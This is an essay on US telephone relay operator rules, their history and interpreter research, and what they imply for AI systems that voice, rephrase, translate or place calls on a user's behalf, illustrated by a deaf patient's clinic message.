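# Telephone relay operator rules as a model for AI that speaks for people

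## How a relay call works and what the operator may not do

A telephone relay service lets people who are deaf, hard of hearing or speech-disabled hold telephone conversations with people who speak and listen in the usual way. An operator turns one caller's typed text or sign language into speech, and the other caller's speech into text or sign. Telephone companies in the United States have had to provide relay since 1993. Federal rules require operators to repeat everything, keep no record of the conversation, tell nobody about it and accept every call.

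AI systems now do similar work. Software reads typed messages aloud, rephrases a user's blunt sentence more politely, translates a live conversation, or calls a restaurant to book a table. The person at the other end hears a voice that is not the user's, and the user depends on that voice to get things right. Since the early 1990s, relay operators have worked under written rules about what a go-between owes the person it speaks for. Those rules are a natural candidate for a model for AI, though their drafters had human operators in mind.

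The user is the person the intermediary speaks for. The other party is the person it speaks to, who did not choose the intermediary. In US rules, the operator is a "communications assistant", or CA.

### A typed call from dialing to hang-up

The oldest form of relay uses a text telephone, or TTY, a device with a keyboard and small screen that sends typed characters over an ordinary telephone line. Suppose a deaf patient wants to move an appointment at a clinic. The first steps described here come from *TTY (Text Telephone)*, a guide for callers from Maryland's state relay service, Maryland Relay.

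The patient dials 711. A greeting appears on the screen with the operator's identification number, followed by "GA", short for "go ahead", which marks the end of a turn. The patient types the clinic's number and any special instructions. The operator dials and types what is happening on the line: dialing, ringing or busy. When a receptionist picks up, the operator types the receptionist's greeting and adds "(m)" or "(f)" for a male or female speaker.

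Some receptionists have never taken a relay call. The operator asks the person who answers whether they are familiar with relay and explains it if not, according to *TTY (Text Telephone)*, a guide from the private provider Hamilton Relay. Washington State's social services department (DSHS) describes the same step for its own service.

The patient then types, and the operator reads the words aloud. The receptionist answers, and the operator types the answer word for word, along with any background noises. Each side waits for "go ahead" before taking a turn. To finish, the patient types "GA to SK" or "SK SK", where "SK" means "stop keying". The operator stays on the line in case the patient wants to make another call.

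Federal standards in *Miscellaneous Rules Relating to Common Carriers*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), require operators to type at least 60 words a minute and relay in real time. Ordinary speech is more than twice that fast, so the receptionist has to slow down or wait. An operator must also stay with a typed call for at least ten minutes unless it ends sooner, and the provider must make its best effort to supply an operator of the gender the user asks for.

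The call is stranger for the clinic staff who answer it. North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS) warns medical staff in *Handling relay service phone calls with Patients that have Hearing Loss* (2020) that some operators announce a relay call and some do not. It asks staff not to mistake the silence at the start for a sales call, and not to be suspicious if a man speaks for a female patient or a woman for a male one. It also asks them to speak directly to the patient and avoid phrases like "tell her". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone service, acknowledges in its *Telecommunications Relay Service* guide that some people hang up because they take the operator for a telemarketer.

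Maryland Relay tells callers that, apart from relaying the call, operators "do not participate in conversations for any reason". That is nearly true, but even a strict operator adds something to the call. On this simple call, the operator explained relay to a stranger, reported the state of the line, noted the receptionist's gender and decided which noises in the room were worth typing. These additions are small, and most give the patient information that a hearing caller would pick up by ear.

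### Other kinds of relay

TTY relay is in decline. By August 2026 only two companies still provided it, according to an FCC order from that month titled *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services for Individuals with Hearing and Speech*. Newer services divide the work differently. The FCC's proposed rule changes from January 2026, which have the same title, describe the main internet forms.

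In IP Relay, which the FCC recognized in 2002, the user types and reads over the internet. The call otherwise works much like the patient's. Two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, now offer IP Relay with software instead of an operator.

Video relay service (VRS) dates from 2000. The user signs to an operator over a video link, and the operator voices the message to the hearing party and signs the reply. The operator must interpret because American Sign Language (ASL) and English are separate languages with separate grammars. Federal rules therefore require someone who can interpret "effectively, accurately, and impartially". Conversation is much faster than on a typed call, and the FCC's *Video Relay Services* guide attributes the service's popularity to that speed.

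Speech-to-speech relay (STS) serves people whose speech is hard to understand. A specially trained operator listens and repeats the user's words. The user can have the relay service mute their own voice so that the other party hears only the operator.

Captioned telephone service is for people who can speak but have difficulty hearing on the telephone. They talk and listen for themselves while reading captions of what the other party says. The intermediary supplies the captions but never speaks for the user, so an error in the captions misleads the user but does not change the user's own message.

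### The rules on operators

Congress created the duty to provide relay in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, in a provision that is now section 225 of the U.S. Code's *Telecommunications* title. The service is meant to be "functionally equivalent" to ordinary telephoning, so that a person with a hearing or speech disability can communicate by telephone as a person without one can. Until 2010 the definition covered only calls to "a hearing individual". Congress then widened it to calls with one or more people, hearing or not, and named deaf-blind users. Functional equivalence also explains the operator's duties, since an ordinary telephone line does not edit a conversation or keep a record of it.

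Congress did not write those duties out in full. It gave the FCC a year to issue regulations and listed what they had to contain. Three items concern the operator's conduct:

- Under § 225(d)(1)(E), operators may not refuse calls or limit their length.
- Under § 225(d)(1)(F), they may not disclose the content of a relayed conversation, or keep records of it beyond the duration of the call.
- Under § 225(d)(1)(G), they may not intentionally alter a relayed conversation.

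The statute bans intentional alteration but does not contain the word "verbatim". That word comes from an FCC regulation, 47 CFR § 64.604(a)(2)(ii), which requires operators to "relay all conversation verbatim unless the relay user specifically requests summarization". Under the statute alone, an operator who tidied a sentence in good faith might argue that this was not an alteration because the substance had not changed. The verbatim rule prevents that argument. It is also easier to change than the statutory ban, because the FCC could loosen it through a new rulemaking, while only Congress could lift the ban.

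The regulation requires operators to keep every conversation confidential, whatever it is about, even if state or local law conflicts with this rule. Operators may not refuse calls, whether single or in a long series. Relay services must also handle any type of call that telephone companies normally carry, and a provider that considers a type of call technically infeasible must prove it to the FCC.

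A recorded menu does not pause while someone types, so § 64.604(a)(3)(vii) adds a duty that has no counterpart in the statute. When a recording or an automated menu answers, the operator must alert the user with a hot key, which sends a short text notice to the user's screen. The provider captures the recording electronically and keeps it until the call ends. If the user has to call back to get through the menu, the provider may not charge for the extra calls.

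The exceptions are few, and all of them come from the FCC's text.

| Duty | Exception | Paragraph of § 64.604 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim relay | The user specifically asks for a summary. | (a)(2)(ii) |
| Verbatim relay | The user asks for interpretation of an ASL call. | (a)(2)(ii) |
| Verbatim relay | The duty conflicts with laws on using telephone facilities for illegal purposes. | (a)(2)(ii) |
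| Verbatim relay | An STS operator may help the call along while the user keeps control and does not object. | (a)(2)(ii) |
| No disclosure | Section 705 of the Communications Act, the general law on divulging messages, authorizes it. | (a)(2)(i) |
| No records | An STS operator may keep details for a series of calls, with the user's agreement, until the series ends. | (a)(2)(i) |
| No refusal or time limit | A prison's general limits on telephone calls apply to relay calls as well. | (a)(3)(i) |
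| No refusal | A provider may decline a call when the caller's credit authorization fails. | (a)(3)(iii) |

Nothing in the table lets an operator change a message because it seems rude or unwise, and the other party can't ask for a softer version. The rules allow a change in wording only when the user requests it or, in STS, when the user stays in control.

Older copies of the regulation still circulate online and are slightly out of date. The verbatim paragraph is the same in the FCC's *Mandatory minimum standards* (2021) as in the eCFR text current to 4 June 2026. The confidentiality paragraph, which applied only to operators in 2021, now also applies to the companies that provide relay and covers anything people say in a video conference that the operator did not relay. The prison exception is also new since 2021.

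Two FCC documents from 2026 do not change these duties. The August order drops a requirement to support ASCII, an obsolete character format for TTYs, and deletes the definition of that term. This renumbers the definitions after it, so "communications assistant" moves from § 64.601(a)(13) to (a)(12) once the order takes effect. The January proposal would revise many technical and administrative paragraphs of § 64.604 but none in subsection (a), which contains the operator's duties.

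With automation, it matters more who each rule covers. The regulation defines a communications assistant as "a person", and the verbatim rule is addressed only to communications assistants. The confidentiality rule, since its revision, is also addressed to the provider, so its text clearly covers calls with no operator.

### Three things AI does for a speaker

AI intermediaries differ in how much of the message the user composes.

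Some systems only convert between speech and text. Speech recognition software turns speech into written words by estimating which words most probably produced the sound. Synthetic speech, or text-to-speech, generates a voice reading a written text. Together they can carry a typed relay call in both directions, as automated IP Relay does, while the user still picks every word. Recognition software makes mistakes, but the statute bans only intentional alteration.

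Other systems use a language model, which is software trained on a large amount of text to predict the next words. It can make a user's sentence shorter or more polite, or translate it into another language. The user decides what to convey, and the software generates the wording. Relay has only a partial precedent for this, in ASL interpretation and in summaries on request. The FCC's definition of non-English relay covers calls between people who share a language, such as a deaf Spanish speaker calling a hearing one, so it does not include translation from English into Spanish.

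In a delegated call, the user supplies only a goal. Speech recognition transcribes what the other party says, a language model writes each reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. The user may be doing something else during the call.

A single product can offer all of these and switch between them during a call. A service that reads typed text aloud needs only one more setting to "improve" the text first. The receptionist would hear the same synthetic voice either way and would have no way to tell whose phrasing it was.

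### One message, four versions

The patient calling the clinic types: "need move appt, not Tuesday, told you twice already".

People who type their side of a call often write like this because every turn takes time. The grammar may also reflect ASL, in which some deaf people think more readily than in English. Federal rules require operators to be skilled in the "interpretation of typewritten ASL". The line is also ambiguous. It could mean either that the current appointment is on Tuesday and the patient cannot come, or that the appointment is on another day and the clinic must not move it to Tuesday.

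If the message is relayed verbatim, the receptionist hears, "Need move appointment, not Tuesday, told you twice already." The patient typed "appt", which has to be read aloud as "appointment". The operator or synthetic voice also has to use some tone, which the text does not specify. The clipped grammar may sound ruder or odder in a fluent speaker's voice than it looked on the screen. But the receptionist gets the whole message, including its irritation and ambiguity, and can ask which day the patient means.

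A polished version might run: "Hello, I'd like to reschedule my Tuesday appointment, please. I believe I may have mentioned this before." The greeting, the "please" and the complete sentences may well get a warmer response. But this version guesses that Tuesday is the day of the existing appointment. If the appointment is on Monday, the receptionist will search for a booking that does not exist. The complaint is distorted even more, because "Told you twice already" accuses the clinic of ignoring two requests, while "I may have mentioned this" casts doubt on the patient's own memory. A relay operator could not make these changes unasked. Outside STS, the regulation does not allow them even when the user wants them, because a request for polished wording is not a request for a summary.

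A translation for a receptionist who works in Spanish might read "Necesito cambiar la cita, el martes no, ya se lo dije dos veces." This keeps the complaint, the number of times and the uncertainty over Tuesday, but it adds grammar that the original lacked, so the patient sounds brisk where the English sounded broken. English uses "you" for both formal and familiar address, so the software also had to choose between them. It chose the formal "se lo dije" over the familiar "te lo dije", which could sound insolent in a complaint. A patient who reads no Spanish cannot tell that the software made this choice.

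When the patient delegates the call to software, the typed line becomes an instruction, and the receptionist hears something like, "Hello, I'm calling for a patient who needs to change an appointment. What do you have on days other than Tuesday?" The software may or may not mention the two earlier requests. The receptionist then asks for a date of birth, offers Thursday at 9:40 with a different doctor, and asks whether the symptoms have changed. On a relay call the patient would read each question on the screen and type an answer, but here the software has to answer from the information it already has, pause to ask the patient, or make something up. It may accept the different doctor even though the patient never said whether that was acceptable. The patient gets the result, Thursday at 9:40, but can't see how the two sides reached it unless the software supplies a transcript.

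## The view that an intermediary should only transmit

The strictest view of an intermediary's duty to the user is that it should relay the words and do nothing else. Deaf organizations pressed for this in the 1980s, Congress wrote much of it into law in 1990, and the FCC adopted it in the first relay rules in 1991. The FCC at the time described operators as "transparent conduits relaying conversations without censorship or monitoring functions". Karen Peltz Strauss, who quotes the phrase in her history *A New Civil Right* (Gallaudet University Press, 2006), was one of the campaign's lawyers, so the book is a participant's account.

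### Calling through other people

For most of the telephone's history, a deaf person who wanted to make a call had to find a hearing person to make it. In 1964, some deaf parents relied on hearing children as young as three for business calls and medical consultations, according to Gallaudet University Press's summary of *A Phone of Our Own*, a history of the text telephone. Others asked neighbors. Many older deaf Americans still remember this, according to the National Association of the Deaf's *Telephone and Relay Services*.

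In *Memories and Music*, published by the Hearing Health Foundation, a hearing daughter of deaf parents recalls that she loved answering the family telephone. She took messages, or listened and mouthed the caller's words to her parents. Other children of deaf adults told her they found the work a burden. Nothing in her account suggests she misused the role, but a child who takes a message decides which parts of it to pass on.

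*A New Civil Right* describes Henry Kisor, a hard-of-hearing editor at the *Chicago Sun-Times* whose assistant often made his calls. When he fell out with a publisher over a book review, he feared his assistant would be "far too nice", so he wrote to the publisher himself and told him to go to hell. His boss's only objection was that Kisor should have said it by telephone, which would have left no written proof.

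These stories are good evidence that deaf people depended on helpers for phone calls, but weaker evidence that helpers distorted messages. None describes a helper changing a message, though the deaf person on such a call would have had trouble noticing if one did.

### Volunteers and "chatty" calls

With the text telephone, a few calls no longer needed a helper. In 1964 Robert Weitbrecht, a deaf scientist, built a coupler that let teletypewriters exchange typed text over an ordinary telephone line. But both callers needed a machine, and in 1966 the United States had eighteen in operation, according to *A New Civil Right*. By the end of 1972 it had about 2,500.

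Deaf people still needed a go-between to call a clinic or an employer. In about 1968 Paul Taylor, a deaf engineer in St. Louis, persuaded a wake-up call business run from a private home to act as one. In *The St Louis Relay Service*, Taylor recalls that each family paid about two dollars a month. Within a few months there were so many calls that the manager needed more money to continue, and a suicide-prevention charity took over. Similar centers opened around the country during the next two decades. Volunteers staffed many of them, and the money came from donations, bake sales and, in one case, a dance marathon.

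The policy manual of Hi-Line, a relay service in Rochester, New York, survives alongside Taylor's recollections. It required operators to read out exactly what the deaf person typed and type exactly what the hearing person said. If a hearing person began, "Don't type this, but between you and I", the operator had to interrupt and explain that everything would go on the screen. If the hearing person offered to explain the matter and let the operator reword it, the operator had to refuse. Such specific instructions suggest that hearing callers tried to treat the operator as a confidant or a spokesperson.

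When one side could not understand a message, a Hi-Line operator could suggest that the speaker try different words, but the speaker chose them. Hi-Line was still laxer than the later federal rules. Operators could hand a call to a colleague if they had moral objections to it, for example if it was about abortion, and they could break confidentiality in life-threatening cases such as suicide.

Early state programs gave operators more power than that. According to Strauss's *A New Civil Right*, Arkansas refused personal or "chatty" calls, and Wisconsin let operators cut off what seemed to be "long social calls". Some services made operators keep copies of conversations in file cabinets for up to six months. One deaf woman complained about her law firm, which billed every call at its hourly rate. The relay service cut her off after fifteen minutes, so she had to call repeatedly, and her fees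 far exceeded those of hearing clients. Most of these limits came from a shortage of money, but they required someone at the relay center to decide whether a deaf person's call was worth carrying. They are the best-documented harm in this history.

### From charity to utility

A coalition that formed in February 1988 wanted to end restrictions on the frequency, length, hours and content of relay calls. Its goals, listed in Gallaudet University's *Telecommunications Relay Services*, also included complete confidentiality and a strict code of ethics for operators.

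The coalition's chance came with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Senator Tom Harkin, whose brother Frank was deaf, introduced the revised bill in May 1989 with a speech that condemned "patronizing attitudes" toward disabled people. The telephone company U.S. West proposed a federally funded nonprofit corporation to oversee relay. *A New Civil Right* recounts that deaf leaders opposed the proposal because it would have kept relay a kind of charity, dependent on the goodwill of whoever set the budget. Title IV of the Act made telephone companies responsible for relay instead.

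Participants at two conferences in 1990 worked out what the rules should contain. They thought of operators as a human dial tone, a comparison the FCC later made too. More than seventy organizations signed joint recommendations in January 1991, and the FCC soon hired Taylor to help draft the rules.

The new rules overrode much state practice, which Strauss, in *Implementing the Telecommunications Provisions* (1991), shows varied from state to state. Minnesota's contract required operators to relay even obscene or illegal calls, while Arizona and Virginia let them end calls about certain crimes and notify the police. In Texas, the relay provider made operators report conversations that revealed child abuse. The FCC's confidentiality rule ended such reporting. Subpoenas and other lawful official demands could still compel disclosure, but the FCC expected them to be very rare.

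The FCC originally defined an operator narrowly, as a person who "transliterates conversation from text to voice and from voice to ..." (quoted in the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services*, 1998). To transliterate is to change the form of the words without changing the words themselves.

### The common-carrier argument

A common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, passengers or messages for the public and must serve all customers on equal terms. Telephone companies are common carriers and do not choose which calls to connect based on what the callers say. Title IV's ban on refusing calls draws on this idea and refers to "the obligations of common carriers". Strauss argued in 1991 that Congress meant relay users to have the same right as hearing people to send any message they like by telephone.

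This is a strong argument against refusing calls, even though fraudsters have since taken advantage of the operator's duty to accept them. It gives less support to the verbatim rule, because an operator, unlike a telephone line, understands "told you twice already" and has to say it in some tone of voice. A duty to accept every message does not settle how closely the operator must keep to its wording. To settle that, defenders of the transmission view need an argument about the user.

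### Why the operator should have no discretion

A deaf patient can read what the operator types but cannot hear what the operator says to the receptionist. If the operator softens a complaint, the patient cannot tell from the screen, and the receptionist cannot tell without seeing the typed message. An oddly cheerful reply might make the patient suspicious, but it could also just be the receptionist's usual manner.

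Neither side can correct an edit that it cannot see, so any freedom the operator has over the wording is power over the user, even if the operator uses it kindly. The operator decides whether the patient sounds angry or apologetic, and the patient never learns of the decision.

Operators would also decide differently from one another. At a Gallaudet conference a few years before the FCC wrote its rules, Phyllis Shapiro of the California Relay Service pointed out that people used "cut the grass" as a phrase for curing marijuana. She asked what would happen if every operator had to work out what callers meant by it. Strauss adds in *A New Civil Right* that some operators would find a joke obscene when others found it harmless, and that callers who never knew whether their words would be relayed might stop calling. Kisor at least knew his assistant and could predict that she would be too nice,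 whereas a relay user gets a stranger.

A strict rule to relay every word also suits the job. Many early operators were volunteers or earned the minimum wage, and an operator has little time during a live call to consider how a sentence will be received. A supervisor can check whether an operator followed the rule by comparing the text on the screen with the spoken words. If operators were supposed to rephrase wisely, the supervisor would have to judge whether softening a patient's complaint served the patient better, and the operator could defend almost any edit as well meant.

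The rule also blocks changes the user would have welcomed. Its defenders can answer that users who want a softer sentence can type one, but no user can undo an edit without seeing it.

The argument does not fully cover relay users who can hear. A hearing person with a speech disability may type a message, listen as the operator reads it, and object at once if it comes out wrong. For that user, the case for strict relay rests on the right to choose one's own words. The argument also assumes that an operator can transmit without shaping the conversation, which research on interpreters disputes.

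### Whose words they are

Strict transmission also has a legal advantage. In *Germano v. International Profit Association*, a deaf job applicant sued for discrimination, and the trial court excluded his relay conversation with the employer as hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that someone other than the speaker reports. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2008 and called the operator "no more than a language conduit".

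*Transparency and Functional Equivalency* (Strauss, 2009) describes the judges' reasons. The relay service had assigned the operator at random, the operator had no motive to mislead anyone, and federal rules required verbatim relay and forbade intentional alteration. The judges also worried that deaf people could not safely deal with a bank or a doctor by telephone if they could never prove what the other side had told them.

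The FCC had relied on the same idea in 2004, when some medical staff feared that discussing a patient's health through an operator broke federal privacy law. Some wanted operators to sign disclosure agreements first. The FCC ruled that no agreement was necessary, which Strauss takes as confirmation that an operator is not a third party to the call. That describes the operator's legal role, but the operator still hears the diagnosis.

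These decisions would be much harder to defend if operators could improve what people said. Suppose the clinic patient later has to prove that the clinic ignored two requests. "Told you twice already" is useful evidence, but an operator who softened it to "I may have mentioned this" would hurt the patient's case with words the patient never said.

### Relay in Britain

In Britain, a charity ran a similar service, whereas American campaigners had fought to take relay away from charities. The Royal National Institute for the Deaf ran a pilot in London in 1980 and opened a regular service in 1985, which had room for only 170 subscribers. The charity also ran the nationwide relay service that followed in 1991, according to a history by Stephen von Tetzchner that appears with Taylor's account.

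Yet British supporters defended it on much the same grounds. Christopher Jones, who is profoundly deaf and set up a local relay service in the 1970s, wrote in 2011 about deaf people who had to ask a child or a neighbor to give their personal details to a caller. He valued relay because it did not depend on "the kindness of friends, family or strangers".

The national text service is now called Relay UK. In *Deaf-friendly contact methods*, the National Deaf Children's Society explains to organizations that the operator speaks the deaf person's typed message and turns the reply into text. It recommends relay because it lets deaf young people make calls independently. This is advice for people who receive calls and doesn't have the force of the FCC's rules, so it doesn't show that British operators have an equally strict duty. But it suggests that the case for independence can be made without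 American common-carrier law.

### What a transmit-only AI would give up

Relay's early supporters expected machines to take over the job. In 1987 the FCC was interested in "unmanned relay stations", partly because users had so little privacy, and IBM was working on turning keystrokes into synthetic speech. Strauss wrote in 1991 that operators should act as a transparent conduit until such technology replaced them. Operators were standing in for an expected machine that could not rephrase anything. A language model can rephrase, so an AI that only transmits has to leave that ability unused.

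On the clinic call, such a system would read out the patient's line as typed, apart from expanding "appt". It could not add "hello" or "please", drop the complaint, correct the grammar or choose between the two meanings of "not Tuesday". If the receptionist asked for a date of birth, the system would have to pass the question on, even if it had the answer stored.

The rule would also protect the receptionist's words. Some speech recognition software masks swear words or leaves out hesitations, even though "Um, Thursday, I think" is a less certain offer than "Thursday". A transmit-only service would have to turn those features off.

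This rules out much of what makes an AI assistant attractive. In return, the patient knows that the software is meant to say exactly what they typed. Recognition errors and mispronunciations remain, but the patient does not have to wonder whether the software reworded the message to improve it.

Some arguments for strict relay apply to software better than others. The concern about unseen edits applies fully, because a deaf patient can hear neither an operator nor a synthetic voice. It also applies to a hearing person who uses AI to translate into a language they do not know. Differences between operators matter less if every caller uses the same model, but one company's ideas about politeness could then affect a very large number of calls. Operators' lack of time and training is a poor reason to restrict software. The common-carrier argument is the weakest outside relay, because a company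 that sells a writing or calling app does not normally have a telephone company's duty to serve everyone.

### When the literal message sounds rude

Critics of literal relay can argue that it may not give the deaf patient in the clinic call the equivalent of an ordinary telephone call. A hearing patient might say "I've told you twice already" with a sigh or a laugh, hear the receptionist's voice stiffen, and soften the next sentence. The deaf patient gets little warning that the receptionist has taken the words badly.

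Relay's supporters knew about this problem. Participants at the 1990 conferences called for operators to use suitable tone and diction. They also debated how far operators should turn ASL-influenced typing into standard English, but that question is not on Strauss's list of points that consumers and industry agreed on. Strauss wrote in a 1991 article that most users wanted their messages relayed verbatim, except for ASL users who wanted interpretation. An older version of the FCC's rule let operators depart from verbatim relay only to summarize on request, and the exception for ASL came later.

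The usual reply is that users should decide how they sound. The patient typed "told you twice already" because the clinic had ignored two requests, and could have typed a milder version with only a few more keystrokes. Hearing people are often rude on the telephone, and Kisor's boss recommended it. To follow that advice through relay, Kisor would have needed an operator who repeated "go to hell" word for word and kept no copy.

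The reply works well for Kisor, who edited English for a living and knew how he sounded. It is less convincing for a patient who thinks in ASL, and who chose the typed words but may not realize how they come across when a fluent speaker reads them aloud. A strict operator cannot point this out. Hi-Line barred operators from giving advice even when a caller asked for it, and the FCC has taken the position that an operator, as a "transparent entity", generally may not ask the caller questions.

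Confusion is easier to clear up than seeming rudeness, because the receptionist can ask which day the patient means but is much less likely to ask whether the patient meant to be rude.

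## The view that every interpreter shapes the conversation

Both the FCC and the court in *Germano* called relay operators conduits. Researchers who study recordings of interpreters use the same word for what they consider a mistaken view of what interpreters do. They argue that anyone who interprets a conversation has to make choices that affect it, so nobody can obey a rule against making them.

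### The conduit metaphor

People often talk as if speakers put ideas into words and listeners take them out again. In *The conduit metaphor* (1979), the linguist Michael Reddy argued that this way of talking leads people to picture language as a pipe that carries thoughts from one person to another. If language worked like that, understanding would take little effort, and a misunderstanding would mean that the speaker or listener had been careless.

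Reddy's alternative is a story about toolmakers who live on separate plots and can exchange only drawings. One has land full of trees and draws a rake for leaves. A neighbor with rocky ground follows the drawing and makes a tool for moving stones. The mailing-list post *20.092 problematic metaphors* quotes a passage in which Reddy applies the idea to libraries. He says the shelves hold only marks, and readers have to rebuild a culture from them with whatever skill and experience they have.

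If Reddy is right, an interpreter cannot pass on a meaning unchanged. The interpreter has to work out what the first speaker meant and then choose new words, from which the second person will work out a different meaning. This applies less to an operator who reads typed English aloud, since the operator can pronounce a sentence without fully understanding it. The criticism is therefore more serious for video relay and translation than for typed relay.

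### An interpreter takes the blame

Cecilia Wadensjö, a Swedish researcher and state-authorized interpreter, knew from practice that interpreters were expected to translate everything, add nothing and stay neutral. Interpreters often compared themselves to a copying machine or a telephone. *Dialogue Interpreting and the Distribution of Responsibility* (Wadensjö, 1995) examines a few minutes of a recorded interview at a Swedish police station. A Russian-speaking woman, Alisa, was applying for a residence permit. A police officer typed the report that would determine her case, and Ilona interpreted.

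The officer asked how Alisa, a midwife and gynecologist, could use her profession in Sweden. She answered that she would have to "retrain", and Ilona used the equivalent Swedish verb. Alisa added that she did not know Swedish but that Sweden probably needed doctors like her too. The officer was puzzled because "retrain" suggested to him an entirely different profession. He asked whether she meant learning Swedish or taking a refresher course. Instead of translating the question, Ilona told him "it was my fault" and said that this was just what Alisa had in mind.

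Ilona had not checked with Alisa, whose first answer may have shown a real willingness to change careers. The officer's report did not mention a career change. Alisa heard the report at the end and could have corrected it, but she had missed the moment when Ilona and the officer decided what she meant. Afterward Ilona was irritated with herself because her translation had been correct.

Wadensjö does not blame this on one interpreter's weakness. The officer first asked Alisa what she meant, then lowered his voice and asked whether "we" could clear this up, which sounded like a request to Ilona. In Wadensjö's analysis, interpreters always translate what people say and, at the same time, coordinate who speaks to whom and about what. According to the publisher's summary, her 1998 book *Interpreting as Interaction* argues that interpreters cannot always keep to their prescribed role as a "non-person".

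### Turns, questions and confusion over who is speaking

An interpreter, unlike a telephone line, cannot carry two voices at once. In *A sociolinguistic analysis of the interpreter's role in simultaneous talk* (1992), the American linguist Cynthia Roy studied a videotaped meeting between a deaf student and a professor. She found that when their talk overlapped, the interpreter decided who would get the turn. Many of these decisions depended on the interpreter's understanding of the social situation, which a conduit would not need.

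Melanie Metzger recorded a similar overlap in a medical role play, which she analyzes alongside a real pediatric examination in *Participation Frameworks* (1999). In the role play, a doctor tells a deaf ulcer patient to limit how much milk he drinks. The patient sees the sign for "limit" and immediately asks what it means. He doesn't see himself as interrupting, but the interpreter is signing a few words behind the doctor, who has already moved on to the dangers of drinking a gallon of milk on an empty stomach. The doctor talks over the interpreter's voicing of the question, and the interpreter repeats it when the doctor has finished.

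Metzger counted everything the two interpreters said or signed that did not come from someone else. The student interpreter in the role play made 15 such additions in 117 utterances, or 13%. The professional at the pediatric examination, where a deaf mother had brought her sick son, made 29 in 387, or about 7%.

| What the interpreter added | Student, role play | Professional, real examination |
|---|---|---|
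| Getting someone's attention | 0 | 12 |
| Showing who was speaking | 4 | 3 |
| Repeating something | 1 | 4 |
| Asking for clarification | 0 | 3 |
| Explaining what was happening | 4 | 0 |
| Introducing herself | 2 | 0 |
| Answering a question | 3 | 1 |
| Dealing with physical interference | 1 | 6 |

Many of the additions gave the deaf person information a hearing person would have picked up by ear, such as that a nurse had come in. Relay operators do the same when they type "ringing" or "(f)".

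Other additions changed what people went on to say. The pediatrician said that the boy had "bilateral otitis", and the interpreter asked, "he has what?" The doctor then explained that it affected both ears. The mother therefore received a plainer account because of the interpreter's question. If the interpreter had known the term and translated it, the mother might have asked for an explanation herself or let it pass.

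Earlier in the examination, the mother had said that she tried giving her son something after he vomited. The interpreter voiced this as "I", as interpreters normally do, and the doctor could not tell which woman "I" meant. He pointed at each in turn and asked, "You tried or she tried?" The interpreter signed this to the mother as "I tried or you tried?" The signed version did not show that the doctor was talking about the mother to someone else, so she could not object to that, but she did explain to him that the interpreter was speaking for her.

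Both interpreters tried to stay out of the conversation. They generally did not answer questions the doctors asked them, and the only question the professional answered was the researcher's, about the camera. This restraint caused its own problems. When the doctor in the role play asked, "is there a sign for ulcer?", the student did not reply but told the patient, in sign, that the doctor had asked her something. The doctor waited, then gave up. In *The Interpreter's Paradox*, a later chapter of the same book, Metzger concludes that a short conventional answer disturbs a conversation less than silence or a long explanation.

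About three quarters of the interpreters' additions in each recording were in sign alone. The doctors did not know what the interpreters had said, so the deaf participants learned more about the interpreters' part in the conversation than the hearing ones did. On a VRS call, that imbalance may protect the user, but the other party has no way of noticing it.

Two encounters, one of them staged, cannot show how interpreters behave in general. The counts also partly support the opposing view, since more than nine in ten of the professional interpreter's utterances relayed what someone else had said. But the counts leave out choices made within a translation, such as changing "she" to "you", and those may matter more than the remarks an interpreter openly adds.

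Misunderstandings may also be harder to fix when everything passes through a third person. In *Some Thoughts on Repair in Interpreter-mediated Asylum Interviews*, Wadensjö (2025) studied recorded interviews and found that some of the usual ways of fixing a misunderstanding tend to stop working, partly because people do not take turns in the normal order. The clinic receptionist can still ask which day the patient means, but an interpreter may answer, as Ilona did, before the question reaches the patient.

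### What could replace neutrality

If interpreters cannot avoid influencing a conversation, they need guidance on how to do it. *Redefining the Role of the Community Interpreter* (2014), by Peter Llewellyn-Jones and Robert G. Lee, offers one approach. It describes an interpreter's role as a space with three dimensions: how far interpreters present themselves as people in their own right, how closely they align with each participant, and how actively they manage the conversation. This "role-space" grows and shrinks with the situation. In a courtroom, where a judge controls who speaks, an interpreter might do very little of any of the three. At a clinic, the same interpreter might greet the doctor and answer a question about the sign for "ulcer", because ignoring the question would be odd.

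Robyn Dean and Robert Pollard based their demand-control schema, first published in 2001, on an idea from research on stress at work. The schema compares the demands of an assignment with the interpreter's means of dealing with them, which they call controls. Demands may come from the surroundings, the people, the way someone speaks or signs, or the interpreter's own thoughts and feelings. Controls include preparing beforehand, asking for a repetition during the assignment and discussing a difficult case afterward. Dean and Pollard judge a decision by its likely consequences, so an interpreter must also justify doing nothing.

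Both accounts fit the recordings better than the idea that an interpreter works like a telephone. But they allow the interpreter a good deal of discretion, and the deaf clinic patient still cannot hear how the interpreter uses it. The ban on intentional alteration also has no exception for changes that seem best for the conversation.

### Words or spirit

The professional code for American sign language interpreters falls somewhere between the two positions. The National Association of the Deaf and the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf, the interpreters' professional body, adopted the NAD-RID Code of Professional Conduct in 2005. Under the code, interpreters should convey the "content and spirit" of a message in language that the participants readily understand, correct their mistakes promptly, and refrain from giving advice or personal opinions.

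The verbatim rule governs the operator's wording. On a typed call, a strict operator says "Need move appointment", because that is what the patient wrote. An interpreter who follows the spirit of a signed message would say "I need to move my appointment", since English words in ASL order would make a fluent signer sound confused. The FCC's exception for ASL interpretation removes most of this conflict for VRS operators. In a document on relay and businesses, the National Association of the Deaf (2020) lists the FCC's requirement for accurate and impartial interpreting and its ban on intentional alteration among the controls on operators.

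The code also doesn't let an interpreter make people sound nicer. If the patient signs "told you twice already" with obvious annoyance, the annoyance is part of the spirit of the message, and "I may have mentioned this" fails to convey it. The interpreter may choose the English grammar and must choose a tone of voice, but should choose both to match the signer.

### Judgment in a call center

Video relay interpreters have fewer of the controls that Dean and Pollard describe. An interpreter going to a hospital can ask beforehand what the appointment is about. A video relay interpreter may interpret a stranger's call with a bank, then someone else's call with a divorce lawyer, with no chance to prepare for either.

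In *Video Relay Service Interpreters* (2011), the sociologist Jeremy Brunson used observation and interviews with interpreters to trace how federal rules and company procedures shaped what interpreters could do on a call. Erica Alley interviewed VRS interpreters for *Professional Autonomy in Video Relay Service Interpreting* (2019). They described a conflict between training that taught them to use judgment and a workplace that limited it, though they still found some room for discretion.

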